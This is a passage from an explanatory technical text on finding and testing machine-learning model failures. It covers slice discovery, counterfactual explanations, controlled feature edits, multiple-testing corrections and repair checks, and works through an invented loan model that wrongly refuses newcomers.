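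The students could not have spotted the wrong descriptions by checking how well they fitted the slice. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all the slices from the two tools. The three students who looked at each slice also often disagreed about what they saw. They all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

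Johnson and colleagues think coherent slices can mislead users because the tools deliberately select errors. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of trains in snow, and the model misses the train in 20 of them, the same 10% rate as for trains elsewhere. A tool that groups similar errors might put those 20 photographs in one slice. Since they all show snow, a user would naturally conclude that snow causes the failures, although the model finds 90% of the trains in snow.

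Several students asked to see photographs from outside the slice, which would have helped here. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look specifically for counterexamples, such as snowy photographs in which the model did find the train. The study was small and the tools are now several years old, but a newer tool that selects errors the same way can mislead people for the same reason.

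### Slices and counterfactuals

A slice shows where errors are concentrated and, with a count of the correct predictions, how common they are. It does not show which change would prevent them. The lender counted eight wrongful refusals among the 12 applicants with no local history, but this count cannot show whether the missing history or a recent change of job leads to the refusals.

Unlike methods that find groups of failures, a counterfactual shows what change to a single input would alter the model's decision, but it doesn't show how common the error is. For a rejected applicant, it might show that another year of credit history would have led to an approval, while a longer time in the same job would have made no difference.

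The lender can combine the two methods by searching for a correction to each of the eight wrongful refusals in the slice. The slice already gives the number of errors. If adding a year of history corrects most of them and a longer time in the job corrects none, short history is a possible cause. The lender can also use the four correct refusals in the slice to measure the damage rate.

To find out whether a concept explains the errors in a slice, a developer has to set the concept to its true value and count how many predictions become correct. CB-SLICE already does part of this, because it changes concepts and measures the effect on the prediction. But its score counts any change in the class probabilities, including a change towards another wrong class.

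## How to test a suspected failure before acting on it

Counterfactuals, concepts and slices can all suggest why a model fails, but each suggestion comes from errors the developer has already seen. Even a correction that works on many other known errors, like those for the heartbeat recordings, only makes an explanation worth testing. Before collecting training data or changing the model, the developer should try the explanation on new inputs:

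1. State the hypothesis in words, naming the true class and the feature that may cause the errors. For example, "The model often misclassifies bald eagles that are too young to have white heads."
2. Gather fresh labelled cases that fit the description, and choose them without looking at the model's predictions.
3. Compare the error rate on these cases with the rate on a matched control, which is a set of inputs with the same true class that lack the feature but are otherwise similar.
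4. Change only the suspected feature in individual inputs, and count how many predictions change.
5. Allow for the number of hypotheses tested, because each one is another chance of a false alarm.
6. Repair the model, keeping some of the fresh cases out of the repair.
7. Test the repaired model on those cases, on the control and on other slices.

Step 3 shows whether the model does worse on young eagles. Step 4 tests whether their dark heads are the reason, since photographs of young eagles may also show more nests.

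### Three suspected flaws in an image classifier

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* applies part of this procedure to three hypotheses about ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The researchers generated counterfactuals from photographs the model had misclassified, aiming each at the photograph's true class.

Their method adds noise to a compressed version of the photograph, then uses an image generator to remove the noise in small steps. At each step, the classifier's gradients push the image towards the true class, and a distance penalty keeps it near the original. Some of these pushes would change the classifier's output without changing anything a person could recognise. The method therefore compares the push in each region with the direction the generator would move the image towards that class, and discards any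 push that differs by more than a set angle (50 degrees for these photographs). In a larger test, the classifier assigned the intended class to about 84% of the counterfactuals, compared with 98% without this filter.

The counterfactuals suggested that the model misses young bald eagles because their heads and tails are not yet white, mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas, and confuses closed-toe sandals with running shoes. All three explanations are plausible, but the generator may have added the white head even if the classifier's prediction didn't depend on it. The result also depends on the random noise, so the researchers recommend generating several counterfactuals for each photograph.

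To see whether the flaws extended beyond single photographs, they first tried to create test images with an editing model, which often failed to follow the instructions. They then looked for photographs on the internet. The reported percentages fit 50 photographs for each flaw:

| Suspected flaw | Misclassified | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young bald eagles | 44 of 50 | 88% | 76% to 94% |
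| Painted wooden spoons | 37 of 50 | 74% | 60% to 84% |
| Closed-toe sandals | 24 of 50 | 48% | 35% to 61% |

These high error rates show that the original mistakes were not isolated. The rates for a fair sample are less clear, because the researchers give no rule for choosing the photographs. If they preferred ones that resembled the original mistake, the rates are too high for young eagles or painted spoons in general. But ImageNet's photographs also came from the internet, so the model may have been trained on some of the new ones, which would make the rates too low.

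A developer can avoid the first problem by deciding in advance how to choose the photographs. For example, they could take the first 50 search results for "juvenile bald eagle" that a birdwatcher confirms, and wait until the set is complete before running the model. Comparing the new photographs with the training images would deal with the second problem.

Selection can distort tests on text too. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (Chan, Amini and El-Assady, 2023) presents a tool for writing new test cases for models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. One model treated "a woman, man, and two children" as implying that the four were a family, which the sentence does not state. Users can check how hard each new case is for a model and rewrite the easy ones. On a small set that Chan and colleagues wrote this way, a model trained to be more robust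 was right only about 30% of the time. Such a set can expose weaknesses, but it can't show how often the model fails on ordinary sentences of the same kind.

### A control for the sandals

The ImageNet test had no control. This matters most for the sandals, because the model may be bad at recognising all kinds of sandals. A suitable control would be open-toed sandals, found through the same search engine and photographed in similar ways. For the other two flaws, the controls would be adult bald eagles and unpainted wooden spoons.

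Suppose the researchers had collected 50 open-toed sandals and the model had misclassified 12 of them, or 24%, which is half the rate for closed-toe sandals. If the toes made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2.1% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. A developer testing only one hypothesis would normally accept the gap as significant, because 2.1% is below the 5% threshold.

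But the researchers tested three hypotheses. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to allow for this, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 1.7%. The result for sandals would just miss that threshold, so the sensible response would be to collect more photographs.

The number of tests should include every hypothesis that the developer tried on the fresh cases, even those the cases did not support. Hypotheses dropped before that point do not count, since the fresh cases did not influence that choice. A developer who tries 20 descriptions on the same 50 photographs and reports the best one has lost the advantage of fresh cases, and needs either a much stricter threshold or another set of fresh cases.

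### Changing one feature at a time

Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, automate much of the path from local counterfactuals to tested hypotheses:

1. Generate counterfactuals for a number of images.
2. Use a model that compares pictures to describe each change in words, such as a red object turning purple.
3. Give a language model all the descriptions, along with the prediction before and after each change, and ask it for general rules.
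4. Drop the rules whose concept has little statistical connection with the predictions. For the others, add the concept to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and run the classifier again.
5. Combine promising rules and test the combinations.

Step 3 is necessary because one counterfactual usually fits several rules. If changing a red metal ball to brown changes the prediction, the classifier may be responding to red objects, red metal objects or brown objects.

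The filter in step 4 calculates

directed information = I(*c*; *y*) / H(*c*)

where *c* records whether the concept is present and *y* is the prediction. H(*c*) is the uncertainty about the concept, and I(*c*; *y*) is how much of it disappears once we know the prediction. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the prediction always reveals whether the concept is there.

The second part of step 4 measures the causal concept effect:

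CaCE = | average of (*M*(with the concept) − *M*(without it)) |

*M* is 1 if the classifier predicts the class in question and 0 otherwise. Suppose a test adds or removes a concept in 100 images, and the concept's presence switches 30 predictions to the class and 10 away from it. The effect is (30 − 10)/100, or 20%. Switches in opposite directions cancel out, so both counts are worth reporting.

On a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young", the two measures ranked the features differently:

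| Feature | Directed information | CaCE |
|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 6.5% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.0% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Glasses, with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes | 65.6% | 26.8% |

Neck wrinkles are common in faces that the classifier classifies as old, but adding or removing them rarely changed the classification. Glasses had a weaker statistical association with being classified as old, but the largest effect of any single feature in the published extract. This is probably because glasses are associated with the label "old" in the training data.

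To test whether GIFT finds the right rule, Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, each with a hidden rule such as "contains a yellow rubber object". GIFT ranked the true rule first in 11 cases. In the other case, it proposed "red object" (an effect of 43%) and "metal object" (12%), and combining them gave the true rule, "red metal object" (62%). When the researchers replaced the descriptions of changes with separate descriptions of each image, GIFT succeeded in only four of the 12 cases.

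Even the true rules had effects of only 24% to 72%. A perfect edit should flip an accurate classifier's prediction nearly every time, so many edits must have failed or the classifiers must have made mistakes. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a hypothesis until someone has looked at the edited images. A high score needs checking too, because an editor that adds a car may also alter the light or the road. Adding an irrelevant object of the same size shows how many predictions change just because the image was edited.

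A test on driving scenes was closer to a real investigation. The classifier predicts whether a car can turn right, and its makers had planted a flaw by labelling training images with vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right". GIFT produced 13 hypotheses, and three passed the filter: dense traffic (an effect of 51%), dense traffic in the left lane (45%) and dense traffic close to the car (27%). The planted flaw ranked second, behind dense traffic in general, which sounds like a reasonable basis for the prediction. Dense traffic usually includes traffic in the left lane, so a developer who looked only at the top result could have missed the flaw. Adding vehicles only to the other lanes would show whether dense traffic has an effect without vehicles on the left.

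GIFT explains both correct and incorrect predictions, and its tests do not use true labels. A developer who wants to explain errors can start GIFT with misclassified images and their true classes, then count corrections and damage separately in step 4.

Some features are easy to add without an image generator. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital's tag onto X-rays of hands. They started with untagged images that the model had placed outside the suspected class, and their "spurious score" is the share of these that switched to that class once the tag was added. They treated a score above 0.85 as proof that a model relied on the tag and a score below 0.1 as proof that it didn't.

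### Flaws that nobody suspects

This procedure starts with a hypothesis, and explanations may be a poor way to get one. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then examined them with three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of the pixels that matter most, measures of the influence of named concepts, and lists of the training images that had most affected a prediction.

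Heatmaps and concepts could reveal the tag and the stripes if the researchers already knew what to look for and chose images that contained it. Even then, both methods were poor at revealing the blur. On images without the planted feature, none of the explanations reliably distinguished a flawed model from a sound one. Heatmaps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that did not use it.

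The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had been told about possible spurious features. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
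|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people who had not been told what might be wrong with the flawed model more cautious about it, but only as far as the middle of the scale. The only group that rejected the model had been told about the possible flaw and had seen a concept explanation that measured it.

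Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which may do better. Zablocki and colleagues cite an earlier user study of the driving classifier in which participants could look through several counterfactual images. In that study, 65% of participants noticed the problem with the left lane.

Automated searches for hidden flaws have trouble too. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can see the different ways a model reaches its predictions. It struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the spurious link. Developers most need those images because, if every horse photograph in both the training and test sets has a copyright tag, a model that relies on the tag will pass the test. Fresh cases should therefore include horses without tags and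 tags without horses, even if someone has to find them.

A study of practitioners is more encouraging. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 people with machine-learning experience a flawed classifier of ten bird species. In its training photographs, for example, a cactus appeared with every gila woodpecker and no other bird. Participants could explore error counts, photographs, heatmaps and lists of the features the model used for each species. Two-thirds identified bugs successfully, and the average was 3.5 bugs with a suitable correction.

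Participants had to combine local and global explanations to work out why the model had misclassified an American goldfinch. The lists showed that the model recognised pine grosbeaks by the colour red, and the local explanation showed that the brightness of the photograph had made the goldfinch look red.

The participants had advantages over those in the other study. They could move freely between explanations and labelled errors, and the researchers discussed four specific failures with them after a period of free exploration. They rarely looked for flaws behind correct predictions, such as the model's use of water to recognise hooded mergansers, unless prompted. All 18 used the same interface, so we can't tell how much they would have found from the photographs and error counts alone.

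Several participants formed a hypothesis from very few images, did not check it and proposed a correction for a problem that the model didn't have. One decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species, then looked at more species and took this as confirmation, without examining which colours caused trouble. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A matched control makes this mistake harder to make, because the developer has to look at cases where the hypothesis predicts that the model will succeed.

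### Checking the repair

For each of the three ImageNet flaws, the researchers used 25 of the new photographs for training and kept the other 25 for testing. They retrained only the model's last layer, on the ImageNet training set plus the 25 training photographs. Errors on the test photographs fell by 40% for eagles, 32% for spoons and 16% for sandals.

These figures match 10, 8 and 4 fewer errors out of 25, so they are probably percentage points. If the test photographs were as difficult as the full sets, the error rate after the repair fell from 88% to 48% for young eagles, from 74% to 42% for spoons and from 48% to 32% for sandals.

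The result for sandals could also be luck. Even if the repair changed only four predictions, all for the better, four changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the improvements for eagles and spoons.

Two more measurements would have made the test more useful. Retraining the last layer in the same way but without the new photographs would show whether the photographs caused the improvement. Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison between targeted and generic training pictures. Testing the repaired model on other images would give the damage rate. A model that has learned to accept painted spoons may now mistake some maracas for spoons, and the researchers report no accuracy for maracas or any other class after the repair.

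Delzer and Bender compared several repair methods when data was scarce and both the training and validation sets contained a strong spurious link. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds counterfactual examples to the training data to break the link, was the most consistent. Explanations may therefore be more useful for repairing known flaws than for finding new ones.

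The same study found that choosing between repaired models was unreliable because the validation sets contained so few images without the link. With five such images, one changed prediction changes accuracy on them by 20 percentage points and may determine which model the developer chooses. The developer should therefore collect enough of these images before starting the repair.

Overall accuracy cannot replace these checks. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) compared six commercial services before and after an update. Three tag the contents of photographs, and three are language models that answer questions. For the tagging services, the researchers used an adapted version of Domino to look for slices on which the old and new versions differed, and people then checked and edited the slice descriptions. The researchers tested each change for significance with a Bonferroni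 correction, which lowers the threshold from 5% to about 0.04% for 113 slices.

They found 63 cases in which a tagging service had become significantly worse on a slice. In 52 of them, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points. Google's service improved slightly overall between 2020 and 2022, with accuracy up by 0.7 points, but several of its slices got much worse:

| Slice of Google's results | Change in accuracy |
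|---|---|
| Stop signs | Down more than 60 points |
| People playing baseball | Down 40.9 points |
| People skiing or snowboarding | Down 20.8 points |
| People in black-and-white photographs | Down 17.7 points |

A newspaper that used the service to search its archive would have encountered the last of these, whatever the average was. Accuracy can fall by 60 points on a slice containing 1% of the data while overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, which a small gain elsewhere can easily hide.

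One of the three services, EveryPixel, became slightly less accurate overall, so Eyuboglu and colleagues are not quite right to describe all 63 as cases where overall performance improved. The size of some falls also needs checking on new photographs, because the search favoured slices where the versions differed. The researchers had to match each service's tags to a common list of categories, so a new name for an object could look like a failure to recognise it.

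The language models showed a similar mix of gains and losses. OpenAI's update improved the answers to 21.2% of the questions and worsened the answers to 14%. Scores fell on some slices, but these were too small for the falls to be statistically significant. The largest fall was five points on basketball, based on 57 questions.

A developer can prepare for the check by listing important slices before the repair and setting the largest acceptable drop in performance for each. The list should include the class that the model wrongly predicted before the repair, such as maracas, and any group that new errors would harm most. The list will not catch every problem. The slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues found accounted for only 5% to 17% of the variation in how the tagging updates affected individual predictions.

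## One faulty loan model examined by each method

We can use the invented lender to show how these methods work together, because we know every true label in an invented example. Its model still approves anyone whose income (in tens of thousands) and years of credit history add up to at least 8. This time the lender gives a loan to all 1,000 applicants in a test, whatever the model predicts, and waits to see who repays, so "refused" below means that the model would have refused. Two hundred of the applicants are newcomers, who moved to the country recently and have little or no credit history there.

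| | Newcomers | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly approved | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Wrongly approved | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Rightly refused | 60 | 260 | 320 |
| Wrongly refused | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 820 applicants correctly, so its accuracy is 82%. Newcomers repay slightly more often than other applicants (65% versus 62.5%), but the model rejects 75% of newcomers and only 37.5% of the others.

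### What the lender would see without the test

Real lenders occasionally pay for a test like this. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those the company had accepted in the normal way.

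Without the test, our lender would know the outcomes of only the 550 approved applicants. Of these, 10 of the 50 newcomers defaulted (20%), as did 40 of the 500 others (8%). The obvious conclusion would be that the model is too lenient with newcomers. The lender might then tighten the rule for them, although it already turns away 90 good customers in that group.

Some sources of labels are cheaper. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) looked at whether people refused a mortgage kept up payments on other debts, such as a car loan, but newcomers may have no other debts to check. Where outcomes exist but cost money to obtain, Mansouri proposes starting with those that would most reduce the uncertainty about a model's largest losses. In an experiment on loans with known repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty,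 compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. Outcomes chosen by this method are not a random sample, so the lender could not use them directly to fill in the table above.

### Advice to one newcomer

A newcomer who earns 50,000 and has no local credit history is refused a loan. A local counterfactual explanation might be that they would have got the loan with three more years of credit history.

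The explanation is true, and the newcomer can act on it by waiting. But the lender would give the same explanation to a 19-year-old who grew up in the country, earns 50,000 and has never borrowed. It doesn't mention newcomers and, as before, doesn't depend on whether the refusal was wrong. Explanations for all 450 refusals wouldn't reveal the group either, because the change in each would be more income, a longer credit history or both.

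People may also read more into the advice than it contains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a 2026 paper that also uses a loan example, discusses the natural assumption that exceeding the suggested values can't hurt. That assumption may be false for a complex model. It holds for our lender, whose score can only rise with income and history, but the newcomer can't know that.

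### One change for all the refusals

A global search over the 450 refusals might also return three more years of history as the change. With it, the model would approve every refused applicant who scores at least 5, which includes 90 of the 150 newcomers and 180 of the 300 others. Kavouras and colleagues measure coverage over all refusals, which here gives 270 out of 450, or 60%.

An auditor could use Rawal and Lakkaraju's rules to get separate results for newcomers and other applicants. Here the rules recommend the same change for both groups, with 60% coverage in each, so the auditor would find no recourse bias for a change of this size. But 60% of the refused newcomers would have repaid, compared with 13% of the other refused applicants. The audit would not detect this difference because it uses only the model's predictions.

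The lender has true labels, so it can follow Abid and colleagues and start from known mistakes. Loan features already have names, so it doesn't need a concept bank. Adding three years of history corrects the decision for 100 of the 130 people wrongly refused, or 77%. A search for a shared correction could reasonably return this change as its best result, but that wouldn't single out newcomers, because the change corrects 78% of their wrongful refusals and 75% of the others. It also doesn't correct any of the 50 wrongful approvals, which would need a change in the opposite direction.

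### A group with half its predictions wrong

Slice discovery finds the group at once, provided that the data record when people arrived. The error rate is 100 out of 200 (50%) for newcomers and 80 out of 800 (10%) for the others. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct prediction as 0, the effect size defined by Chung and colleagues is

√2 × (0.5 − 0.1) / √(0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.97

which is large by the usual rule of thumb. Their significance test, Welch's *t*-test, divides the same difference by its standard error and gives about 10.8. A gap that wide would survive a correction for thousands of other slices.

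Comparing applicants with the same true label narrows the problem down further:

| True label | Error rate, newcomers | Error rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 90 of 130 (69%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| Would default | 10 of 70 (14%) | 40 of 300 (13%) |

The model identifies newcomers who would default about as well as it identifies other applicants who would default, but it fails to identify newcomers who would repay.

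To decide which slices to examine first, Konforti and colleagues give a higher rank to those whose errors mostly have the same wrong prediction, since mixed errors are more likely to be noise. Of the newcomers' 100 errors, 90 are refusals, while the others' 80 errors divide evenly between refusals and approvals.

A related method, from *Multiaccuracy* (2018), trains a second model to predict the residual, the prediction minus the true label. If approval and repayment are both coded as 1, a wrongful refusal has a residual of −1 and a wrongful approval has a residual of +1. The average residual is (10 − 90)/200 = −0.4 for newcomers and (40 − 40)/800 = 0 for the others. The method would therefore raise newcomers' scores. It would leave everyone else's scores unchanged if it considered only these two groups.

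A slice made only of similar errors could mislead the lender, as in the example of the trains in snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, a 2024 paper, therefore looks for every example that fits a written description. The lender does the same by counting all 200 newcomers, including the 100 the model got right. The lender could still miss other failing groups. Zhang and colleagues warn that purely statistical searches may not reveal failures that are rare in the test data, and a group with three members among these 1,000 applicants would probably go unnoticed.

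### Three more years for everyone, or only for newcomers

The lender now has a change and a group to test. It first adds three years of history to every refused applicant's record and compares the model's new predictions with the unchanged true labels.

| | Wrongful refusals corrected | Right refusals spoiled | Net correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 70 of 90 (78%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | +50 |
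| Others | 30 of 40 (75%) | 150 of 260 (58%) | −120 |
| All | 100 of 130 (77%) | 170 of 320 (53%) | −70 |

A change that corrects 77% of the wrongful refusals increases the lender's total mistakes by 70 and lowers accuracy from 82% to 75%. People who update models call the 170 predictions that went from right to wrong "negative flips", the term used in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

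Coverage is nearly equal in the two groups, so it cannot explain why the change helps one and harms the other. Most of the difference comes from the number of right refusals. The others have 6.5 right refusals for every wrongful one, while newcomers have fewer right refusals than wrongful ones. Even if the change had overturned only a third of the others' right refusals, as it did for newcomers, it would have overturned about 87 to correct 30 mistakes.

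The result might differ if the applicants actually waited three years, because some of the 170 might have become reliable borrowers by then. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) defines recourse as harmful when it raises the classifier's risk (its expected error) across the whole population after people have changed their features. The lender's test can't show whether that would happen here, because it changed only the records.

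Limiting the change to newcomers gives a net correction of +50 and an accuracy of 87%. The result depends on the choice of change as well as the group. Approving all 150 refused newcomers would correct 90 mistakes and make 60 new ones, for a net correction of +30. Crediting them with three years does better because the model still refuses the 60 with the lowest scores, 40 of whom would default.

These results don't yet allow for the higher cost of a default. The UCI archive, which hosts the German Credit data, specifies a cost of 5 for approving a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. The last column applies those costs:

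| Policy | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 130 | 50 | 82% | 380 |
| Three years for every refused applicant | 30 | 220 | 75% | 1,130 |
| Three years for refused newcomers | 60 | 70 | 87% | 410 |
| Approval of every refused newcomer | 40 | 110 | 85% | 590 |

At these costs, the most accurate policy is slightly worse than leaving the model alone. It corrects 70 wrongful refusals and adds 20 wrongful approvals, so it saves money only if a default costs less than 3.5 times as much as a lost customer. The lender has to work out that ratio from its own accounts before it can conclude that the change is an improvement. It could also test a smaller credit of one or two years, which might reverse fewer correct refusals, but it should then confirm the best option on other newcomers.

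Even after the more accurate change, the model misjudges 50 of the 200 newcomers, an error rate of 25%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The mistakes are also of a different kind, since 30 of them are now loans to people who default, and 43% of the newcomers who would default get a loan.

### Why does history mislead for newcomers?

The test doesn't show that credit history is the faulty part of the rule. Three more years of history adds 3 to an applicant's score, but so would recording 30,000 more income, and lowering the pass mark from 8 to 5 would have the same effect on every decision. All three changes would produce a net correction of +50 among newcomers. We suspect credit history only because we know something about newcomers that isn't in the counts.

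Research on American credit scores partly supports the suspicion. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) studied about 300,000 credit records and found that recent immigrants repaid better than their scores implied. It attributed this to their short credit histories, which resembled those of young people, who tend to repay less well.

Length of credit history also helped to predict repayment among people of the same age, so simply removing it would have discarded useful information. The staff then re-estimated the model within single age groups, so that history could no longer stand in for age. This adjustment, which a lender might make to treat older customers more fairly, lowered recent immigrants' scores.

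Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025), in *Immigration and Credit in America*, followed people who received a US social security number as adults. When they entered the credit market, their scores were on average 20 to 35 points higher than those of non-immigrants, and they fell behind on payments less often. But their credit card limits stayed lower for up to a decade. The researchers think short credit histories may keep limits low even for immigrants with high scores, but they were still investigating the mechanism.

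Our lender's newcomers might repay well for at least two reasons, and the 70 corrected refusals are compatible with both. They may have good records abroad that the lender can't see, in which case it should try to obtain them. Or people who migrate may be unusually careful borrowers, in which case foreign records might add little.

A separate formula for newcomers might not solve the problem either. Blattner and Nelson found that US credit scores were 7% to 9% less accurate for mortgage applicants who belonged to minorities or had low incomes, by a standard measure of how well scores rank borrowers. Training a separate model for each group barely reduced the gap. About half of the gap came from differences in credit records, such as having few loans or a short history.

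Crediting newcomers with three years has a similar limit, because it raises all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The lender probably needs new information to tell more of the remaining good borrowers from the bad ones. The Federal Reserve suggested rent, other regular bills and credit histories from abroad. It also noted that American rules keep national origin out of credit-scoring models, so an American lender might have to define the group by its lack of a credit record. That group would include the 19-year-old who has never borrowed, so the lender would have to recount how many decisions the change corrects and how many it makes worse.

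### Choosing a method

The lender needed several of these methods because each answers a different question:

| Question | Method | Data needed | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have changed this decision? | Local counterfactual explanation | One input and access to the model | Whether the decision was wrong, and how many others share the fault |
| What would change many unfavourable decisions, and must some groups change more? | Global or group-wise counterfactual explanation | The model and the inputs with unfavourable predictions | Which of those predictions were wrong |
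| What change would correct many known errors? | Correction learned from errors | Errors with true labels; for images, usually a set of concepts and access to the model's internals | Damage to correct predictions |
| Where does the model err most? | Slice discovery | Right and wrong predictions with true labels, and attributes or embeddings to group them by | The cause of the errors, and groups that are rare or missing in the data |
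| Which predictions should a person check? | Error detection rule | Labelled predictions and a list of possible conditions | The right answer, and often the reason for the error |
| Does the model depend on this feature? | Controlled edit of one feature | Pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature | Whether depending on it is a mistake |
| Would this repair help, and whom? | Net correction, counted for each group | Fresh labelled inputs, including ones the model gets right | Why the feature misleads, and what each kind of mistake costs |
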